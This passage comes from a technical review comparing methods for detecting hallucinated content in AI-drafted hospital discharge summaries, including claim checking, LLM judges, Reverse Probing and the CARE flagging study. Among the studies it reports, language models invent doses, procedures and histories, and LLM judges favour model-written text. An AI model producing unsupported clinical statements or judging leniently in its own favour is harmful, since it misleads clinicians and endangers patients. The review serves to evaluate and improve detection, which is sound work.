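| One prompt that asks for a list of errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |
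| Facts from the summary against the full transcript, compared by a language model | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Facts from the summary against facts from the transcript, compared by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| The same two lists, compared by text similarity | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on the removed facts but was nearly useless on the natural errors, so a good result on artificial errors is weak evidence that a method will detect real ones. Extracting facts from both texts worked best. Comparing with the full transcript did worse, although BN and colleagues had expected the transcript to help because an extracted fact can lose the context that supports it. They suspect that a short list of facts makes a mismatch easier to find.

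They describe these results as strong generalization, but a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only 13 percent of the variation in the number of errors, and its standard deviation was 0.11. The measure also ignores where the errors are, so a method could count two errors correctly but flag the wrong two facts. The count of natural errors included clinical inferences, which the annotators of the discharge summaries often accepted.

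Text similarity can miss unsupported doses. BN and colleagues counted a fact as supported if its similarity to some fact in the transcript reached 0.75. The similarity between "the patient takes metformin 1000 mg" and "the patient takes metformin" could easily exceed that, even if the transcript never gave the dose.

#### CuraView

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check discharge documents sentence by sentence against much more of the record. Their system first turns a patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results, vital signs and reports into a graph, in which a drug, for instance, has a link to the patient who takes it. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and their neighbors. A language model then writes out its reasoning, decides whether the sentence is a hallucination, names the type of error and grades the evidence:

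- E1: the record supports the statement explicitly.
- E2: the record supports it indirectly, as when long-term metformin implies diabetes.
- E3: the record contains nothing that supports it.
- E4: the record contradicts it.

The metformin dose would get E3 if no dose appears anywhere in the record, and E4 if the medication list has 500 mg. These two cases look the same in a check against the Brief Hospital Course alone.

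A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, tested on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, reached an F1 of 0.831 for contradictions, with 90.9 percent recall and 76.5 percent precision. Its F1 for E3 and E4 together was 0.823. Two simpler methods, one that retrieved passages and one that generated questions, scored 0.639 and 0.631.

The graph may account for little of that lead. Both simpler methods used a large commercial model, Qwen3-Plus. When Ye and colleagues ran CuraView with the same model, F1 for E3 and E4 together was 0.658, only about 0.02 higher. Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of model and from fine-tuning it on errors like those in the test.

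Those errors were artificial too. A language model had rewritten sentences, changing "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis" or "aspirin 81 mg" to "aspirin 325 mg". The sentences came from the Brief Hospital Course, which Reverse Probing uses as the source record. Ye and colleagues left out the discharge instructions, which Reverse Probing checks, because advice is hard to tie to particular evidence in the record.

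CuraView's fine-tuned model is worst at identifying invented facts. When Ye and colleagues scored it on each type of error, its F1 was 0.594 for medication errors and 0.111 for invented facts, though it may still have flagged some of the invented facts under another label. They also applied it to 25 summaries that the medical model Meditron-7B had written without instructions to make mistakes. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classified 38 of the 45 as invented facts, but nobody checked these flags against a physician's judgment. If most errors in real summaries are invented facts, the model's F1 on artificial contradictions is a poor guide to how it would perform on real summaries.

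Precision would also fall on real summaries, where errors are rarer. The program that inserted the test errors puts them in 40 percent of sentences by default. If the test used that setting, the published figures imply that CuraView wrongly flagged about 13 percent of correct sentences. If 5 percent of sentences contained errors, and CuraView caught errors and wrongly flagged correct sentences at the same rates as in the test, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

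### Asking a model to mark the errors

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to act as a judge of the summary. For the metformin sentence, the judge should flag "1000 mg twice a day" as unsupported because the record mentions the drug but no dose. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 28 uses of such judges on clinical language tasks, 21 of which concerned documentation.

Hegselmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on both sets of annotated summaries. They also tested MedCat, a program that recognizes medical concepts, by counting any concept as an error if it appeared in the summary but not in the Brief Hospital Course. The figures are percentages.

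| Method | Doctor-written: precision, recall, F1 | Machine-written: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MedCat | 7.4, 16.4, 10.2 | 3.4, 20.3, 5.8 |
| MedCat, allowing for similar terms | 8.0, 16.1, 10.7 | 3.9, 19.9, 6.5 |
| GPT-4, prompt without error types | 23.3, 16.4, 19.3 | 14.7, 16.7, 15.6 |
| GPT-4, prompt with error types | 20.0, 20.8, 20.4 | 13.0, 21.5, 16.2 |

Matching concepts failed largely because many marked spans, such as "mild", are not medical concepts. Naming the error types in the prompt helped GPT-4 slightly, even though the scoring ignored which type it chose. When the scoring also required the correct label out of eleven, GPT-4's best F1 dropped to 7.5 on the doctor-written set and 9.9 on the machine-written set.

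The scores use partial matching, which by the usual convention gives half credit to a flag that overlaps a marked span without matching it exactly. A recall of 20.8 percent therefore means that GPT-4's flags overlapped between 21 and 42 percent of the marked spans, depending on how many matched exactly, so most errors went unflagged even at the upper figure. GPT-4 had written 60 of the 100 summaries in the machine-written set, so on that set it was partly checking its own output.

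#### Newer judges

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a reason and quote the first unsupported phrase in news summaries. On a set of 235 summaries, about half of them with errors, the models agreed with the original labels 86 and 88 percent of the time. On a set of 1,600, they agreed 89 and 87 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of those summaries had errors, so a program that never flagged anything would have reached 82 percent agreement.

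In many of the disagreements, the label turned out to be doubtful. Two reviewers re-examined up to 100 disputed cases per set. When both models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 percent of the time in the smaller set and 87 percent in the larger one. These figures probably favor the models, since the reviewers were co-authors and saw the models' reasons before deciding. A fluent reason can persuade a reader even when it is wrong, and a clinician reviewing a judge's flags could be persuaded in the same way. Atasoy and colleagues did not re-examine cases in which both models agreed with the label, so any mistakes shared by the models and the label remain.

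Results with clinical text are more mixed. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a judge that verified individual statements agreed with clinicians 93.2 percent of the time, while the best agreement between two clinicians was 88.5 percent. The paper's own tests used six open-weight models and German hospital documents. In letters that explain a tumor board's findings to patients, judges found between 13 and 90 percent of the clinical errors, depending mostly on the model. The judge that found 90 percent agreed least with the experts overall, presumably because it also flagged much correct text. A version of the same model that reasons before answering was more precise but found only 62 percent of the errors.

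The judges also favored text written by models. Pakull and colleagues showed them pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, and then reversed the order. All six judges changed their vote to the model-written summary more often than to the human one. It is unclear whether a judge that marks phrases would be similarly lenient with model-written text, which matters if a hospital uses one to check AI drafts.

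A radiology study, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, likewise found low consistency between six judges and radiologists on hallucinations, with values from 0.37 to 0.55. The judges missed real hallucinations and reported some that weren't there. More detailed instructions helped three of the judges and made the other three worse. Outside medicine, GPT-5 Mini's results in the test by Valjakka and colleagues also changed considerably from one prompt to another.

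### What each approach asks, needs and costs

| | Sampling | Claim-by-claim checking | Prompted judge | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do repeated outputs agree? | Does the record support this claim? | Which phrases lack support? | Which tokens would the annotators have marked? |
| Output | A score per sentence or claim | A verdict per claim, often with evidence | Phrases, with reasons | A score per token |
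| Work per summary | Several new outputs for each sentence or question | One step to split the text, then a check of each claim | One answer | Two passes and feature extraction |
| Expert labels | None | None, unless someone fine-tunes the checker | None, or a few examples | Required |
| Access to the model | Text output is enough | Text output is enough | Text output is enough | Raw scores, hidden states and attention |
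| Typical miss | An error the model repeats every time | A detail lost when the text is split | Depends heavily on model and prompt | An invented word that the record makes likely |

A reviewer can check a reason more easily than a score. In one of CuraView's false alarms, the system flagged an intravenous infusion because the procedure records didn't mention one. A reviewer who reads this can look for the infusion elsewhere in the notes. The detector of Piya and Beheshti similarly lists each flagged phrase with a reason, such as an age that isn't in the source. From a score of 0.54 on "1000", the reviewer learns which part of the summary to check but not what might be wrong with it. But scores let a hospital choose the balance between missed errors and false alarms, which is harder to do with a judge that only lists phrases.

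#### Speed

Xiao and colleagues emphasize that Reverse Probing is fast. It took 17 minutes for 100 summaries, while three sampling-based methods each took 7 to 8 hours, about 25 to 28 times as long. Part of this gap depends on the set-up. One of the three, SE Probes, samples only to create its training data and afterwards needs a single pass per summary, so most of its 7 to 8 hours is spent only once. Fewer samples might also be enough. When Manakul and colleagues cut SelfCheckGPT from 20 samples to 4, its correlation with human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Going from ten explanations per sentence to four would reduce 7.5 hours to about 3.

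The speed claim doesn't extend to prompted judges. A judge processes the record and the summary once, then writes a short answer of perhaps a few dozen tokens. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated summaries of several clinical documents in 22 seconds each, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians. Sending several requests at once would make a large batch much faster. Reverse Probing needs about 10 seconds per summary. The tasks and hardware differ, but the difference in speed is too small to decide the choice between the two methods. Claim-by-claim checking takes longer because every claim needs its own comparison, though Ye and colleagues put the cost of CuraView with a commercial model at about 4 cents per patient.

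#### Labels and access

Labeling is the larger burden for Reverse Probing. The two annotators each spent about 60 hours on the 200 summaries, including discussion, and a hospital with different documents might have to repeat that work. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on hidden states got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy, which isn't trained on labels, did better whether or not the collections matched. A hospital can start using a judge without labels, but it needs some to know whether its judge finds 13 percent of the errors or 90 percent.

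Reverse Probing needs the reader model's internal signals, which rules out most commercial models. This may matter less in Europe. Pakull and colleagues tested only open-weight models because data protection law restricts sending patients' health data to outside commercial servers. A hospital that must run its own model for this reason already has access to the signals Reverse Probing needs.

### No common test

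No published study appears to compare the two-pass method with a strong current judge on the same summaries. The F1 scores in the separate papers aren't comparable, because Reverse Probing's is calculated over tokens and GPT-4's over spans.

Suppose a summary contains three unsupported spans: a ten-token mention of an invented procedure, and the single words "mild" and "daily". One detector flags all ten tokens of the procedure and nothing else, while another flags only the two single words.

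| Detector | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only the procedure | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Flags only "mild" and "daily" | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Neither detector raises a false alarm, yet the two measures rank them in opposite order. Converting one score into the other requires the flags themselves. The test data also differed, because Hegselmann and colleagues scored GPT-4 on all 100 summaries of each set rather than only on a held-out fifth.

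A fair, inexpensive test would give a current judge the test summaries from Reverse Probing, convert the phrases it returns to tokens, and score both detectors by tokens and by spans. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the labels, the test should also include a judge that has seen the 80 training summaries, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

### Uncertainty or hallucination

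Xiao and colleagues would object to part of this comparison. They present Reverse Probing as a way to measure uncertainty, which they call "fundamentally distinct from hallucination detection". They say a hallucination detector checks by outside means whether a text is correct, while an uncertainty measure captures a model's confidence in its own predictions, "independent of ground truth". They cite Yona and colleagues, who define a hallucination as an error made with confidence.

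Nearly all the classifier's inputs come from the reader model, and no second model judges whether the record supports a statement. In the doctor-written set, even plain logistic regression on these inputs beat every baseline with all six reader models, and it relied mostly on the size of the hidden states and how they change between layers. This is evidence that something inside a frozen model responds to unsupported text, and it answers a research question about language models that a second model's judgments would not answer.

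The classifier's output, however, depends on ground truth, because the classifier learns from expert labels of unsupported text. Xiao and colleagues also measure its success against those labels. If the annotators had accepted usual doses as general medical knowledge, retraining on their labels would lower the score of "1000 mg", even though the reader model's probabilities and hidden states would stay the same. In use, the classifier uses signs of uncertainty to detect hallucinations.

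The two ideas also differ at individual tokens. The later pieces of an invented drug name are easy to predict, so a measure of uncertainty should be low for them, but the annotators marked the whole name, so training pushes the classifier's score up. The opposite happens with "fever" in general advice, which is hard to predict but which the annotators did not mark.

The name affects how people would use the scores. A clinician who saw "uncertainty 0.54" beside a dose could reasonably conclude that the drafting tool was unsure of the dose. But the text may have come from a different model that was entirely confident, or from a doctor. "Estimated chance that the record does not support this" would be closer to what the classifier was trained to predict, but that label would require evidence that about 54 percent of tokens with scores near 0.54 are unsupported. The published measures, AUROC,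 AUPRC and F1, don't provide this evidence because they test how well the scores rank and separate tokens, not whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

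## From flagged words to a corrected summary

A hospital can show a detector's flags to the clinician who reviews the draft, or pass them to a language model that rewrites the flagged text. No published study appears to have tried either with flags from Reverse Probing, so the evidence comes from other detectors.

### How much a reviewer would have to check

The example is a 150-token summary in which three tokens, or 2 percent, are unsupported. That is close to the rate in the machine-written set, where three unsupported tokens usually make up a single wrong phrase. The precision and recall values in the table are assumptions. The first pair gives an F1 of 0.30, similar to the results of Xiao and colleagues on the machine-written set. The second pair is a guess at what a lower threshold would give.

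| Assumed precision and recall | Tokens flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Unsupported tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 10% and 80% | 24 | 2.4 | 21.6 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the reviewer has little to check, but most of the errors are in unflagged text. In the second, nine out of ten flags are wrong. If comparing each flagged token with the record took ten seconds, 24 flags would take four minutes, longer than the three minutes Small and colleagues gave their residents to edit a whole hospital course. If the flagged tokens were next to each other, the reviewer could check them as phrases, and eight three-token phrases would take 80 seconds at ten seconds each.

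*CARE*, a system from Stanford, flags whole sentences. GPT-5-mini scores each sentence five times on whether the record supports it, and the system flags the sentence if the average falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on labeled documents so that no more than about 15 percent of documents contain an unflagged hallucinated sentence. With 350 labeled documents, at most 51 may contain such a miss. On AI-written hospital courses, the system flagged 2.3 sentences per summary and caught 86 percent of the hallucinated sentences. The published rates imply that about two in five flags were correct.

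The same procedure would work with Reverse Probing's scores, but limiting missed errors does not limit the number of flags. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with an entailment model, the system had to flag 61 percent of the sentences to stay within the limit, and with a small open-weight model it flagged all of them. The limit also applies to errors as GPT-5 labeled them, although the system flagged 88 percent of the sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated in 46 documents.

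### What clinicians do with drafts and flags

Even without flags, clinicians catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one confabulation, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who edited that draft, all but the least experienced removed the error. A single error can't establish a detection rate, but a flag might have helped in a case like this.

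Flags can save time even when many of them are wrong. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested an AI on 800 routine reports, 14.6 percent of which contained an error. Of the AI's alerts, 56.5 percent were correct, well above the 30 percent assumed in the table. Radiology staff who used the AI reviewed reports faster than those who proofread unaided.

The most direct evidence on flagged summaries comes from *CARE* and is less encouraging. Three clinicians, who also co-authored the paper, completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with flags. They removed or rewrote 56 percent of hallucinated sentences in reviews with flags and 47 percent in reviews without. But in the reviews with flags, they edited 51 percent of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58 percent of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't explain the improvement. One clinician rewrote most summaries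 from scratch and relied less on the annotations. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags.

A reviewer may also read unflagged text less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A wrong rating influences a reader more strongly than a missing flag does, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Still, a detector with 30 percent recall leaves most unsupported words unmarked, and a reviewer who assumed unmarked words were supported would do worse than one without the detector.

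Checking flags also takes time that the draft was supposed to save, and the saving may be small. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomized trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, editing an AI draft took about a minute less per discharge summary than writing from scratch. The confidence interval ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

### Letting a model revise the flagged text

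*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, published in May 2026, tests the second use. Llama 3.1 8B first writes a patient summary from the Brief Hospital Course. A detector tags suspicious text, and the model receives the tagged draft and the record, with instructions to remove or correct tagged passages that the record doesn't support and keep those that are accurate. The cycle repeats until the detector flags nothing or the program reaches a fixed limit.

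The researchers tried detecting errors with MedCat, the program that matches medical concepts in the summary with those in the record, and with a language model prompted to mark errors. They also used the results for preference training, which pairs each original draft with its revision and makes the model more likely to write text like the revision. The trained model can then write summaries without a detector. Clinicians counted the errors in the summaries without knowing which method had produced each one.

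| Method | All errors | Unsupported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| Self-revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Revision guided by the entity matcher | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Revision guided by the prompted detector | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Preference training | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries | 57 | 50 | 7 |

Asking the model to revise without a detector removed most contradictions but added unsupported statements. This may be partly because the revision prompt includes an instruction to add important information missing from the draft. Revision guided by the entity matcher also reduced contradictions, from 8 to 1, but increased unsupported statements from 21 to 24, so the total fell only from 29 to 25. Revision guided by the prompted detector reduced both kinds of error. Preference training cut unsupported statements by two-thirds but left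 the number of contradictions unchanged.

Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries nearly doubled the errors, as expected, because those summaries contain many facts that aren't in the Brief Hospital Course. The model learns to include such facts, but it has to invent them because it can't see the rest of the record.

The counts are small. The clinicians' quality ratings are all consistent with two people each rating 20 summaries, so the test probably covers only 20 patients. If errors occur independently, the difference between 31 and 22 has a standard error of about 7 and could be due to chance. The drop from 29 to 15 is about twice its standard error. The counts also don't adjust for length, and a model that writes fewer details has fewer chances to make a mistake. However, the preference-trained model's summaries scored higher for relevance than the originals, 3.90 compared with 3.23 out of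 5, which suggests that they still contained useful information.

These results don't show whether flags from the two-pass comparison would help, because neither detector used a reader model's probabilities or hidden states. It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the flags mattered, since the preference training that worked best used pairs from the entity matcher, MedCat, whose flags were nearly all wrong in the tests by Hegselmann and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with flags from Reverse Probing, and then with the same number of flags on random words, would answer both questions.

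Cleaning training data may suit Reverse Probing better. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest using automatic detection for this, and their model made fewer errors after training on summaries cleaned by hand. Reverse Probing does best on doctor-written summaries, the ones that need cleaning. A false alarm would only remove a supported phrase from a training example, which no patient would read.

Piya and Beheshti tested a system that revises drafts guided partly by an internal signal, attention to the source. Twenty-three raters, most without a medical degree, compared a draft with its revision for each of three clinical notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity of hallucinations was 3.74 to 4.13 in the drafts and 1.91 to 2.09 in the revisions. The system also used the language model's verdicts, which may account for most of the improvement.

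### Facts that the summary leaves out

In one of Piya and Beheshti's examples, a man's severe nausea has led to suicidal thoughts and a plan. The draft summary leaves this out and includes an invented history of car accidents. The revision removes the accidents, but flagging words in the draft could not reveal that the suicidal thoughts were missing.

A program can look for omissions by starting from the record instead. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure whether a fixed summary becomes less likely:

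change = average log-probability of the summary's tokens with the original source − the same average with the altered source

Suppose the record gives a discharge dose of 50 mg and the program changes it to 100 mg. If the summary says "50 mg", the log-probability of "50" might fall from −0.2 to −4.7. In a summary of 150 tokens, this lowers the average log-probability by 4.5/150, or 0.03. If the summary never mentions the dose, the average should barely move, which suggests that the summary omits it. Both methods score a fixed summary under two inputs, but the two-pass comparison removes the whole record and compares the scores of each word, while COVERAGE-TRACE changes one fact and compares the average over the whole summary. Because of this averaging, a single word has less effect in a longer summary.

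Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools", and the other replaced it with something vaguer, such as "a large share". With up to three altered versions of each source, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, while the best method that only compared the texts reached 0.640. The single-alteration version performed close to chance when it used alterations from other examples, so the effect depends on the chosen fact.

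The method also depends on wording. Subtracting the average effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning lowered the AUROC to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. This would be a serious problem for patient summaries, which put clinical language into everyday words. The results for quantities were the most promising, with an AUROC of 0.888 from a single alteration, but they came from only 20 pairs.

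Someone must also decide which facts to check. Checking 50 facts with three alterations each would take 151 passes for a single summary. *CARE* avoids choosing facts in advance by having a model rate every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. For hospital courses, it had to show the reviewer 62 percent of the source sentences, or about 71 per patient, to miss no more than 15 percent of the omissions on average. That share is high partly because omissions are defined so broadly that GPT-5 labeled nearly half of all source sentences as important omissions, more than a summary one-seventh as long as its source can include.

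In the clinician study, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the system pointed out rose from 50.4 percent without *CARE* to 79.0 percent with it. The share that clinicians pointed out themselves rose only to 60.3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags.

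### Full hospital records

The annotated summaries all have a source record of at most 4,000 characters. A full record is far longer, and the source notes for *CARE*'s private discharge summaries average 359 sentences. Longer records contain more drugs, doses and diagnoses that can make a wrong word likely. A dose that the staff changed on the second day may appear in ten notes and its replacement in two, so an outdated dose in the summary could show a large log-probability gain. Piya and Beheshti also mention copied sections, templates and fragmented timelines. A reader model would have to identify which of several conflicting notes is current, whereas such conflicts are usually already resolved in the Brief Hospital Course.

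Shortening the record first creates other errors. The tool that Small and colleagues tested summarized each note, then each day, then the differences between days, because its models couldn't process the whole record at once. This method often put events in the wrong order. A detector that checked a summary against such a condensed record would repeat those mistakes. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but the published tests of Reverse Probing don't cover them.

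A threshold chosen on short records may not suit long ones. When *CARE* set its threshold on the shorter private discharge records and applied it to the longer ones, 17.5 percent of documents contained a missed hallucination, compared with 12.7 percent after a random split. The rate stayed below the 15 percent target in the other four collections.

Xiao and colleagues tested only English summaries from one hospital and note that other kinds of clinical text remain untested. A hospital in Kyoto or Groningen would need a reader model that handles its language and abbreviations, a system that runs the model and exposes its internals, and probably new labels.

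Clinicians' edits might supply some of those labels. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared AI drafts from routine care with the notes that clinicians approved. A hospital that keeps both versions could collect the words its clinicians deleted or replaced. Many of those edits would concern style or length, so a person would still have to pick out the ones that corrected an unsupported statement. Errors that the clinicians missed would also be labeled as supported.
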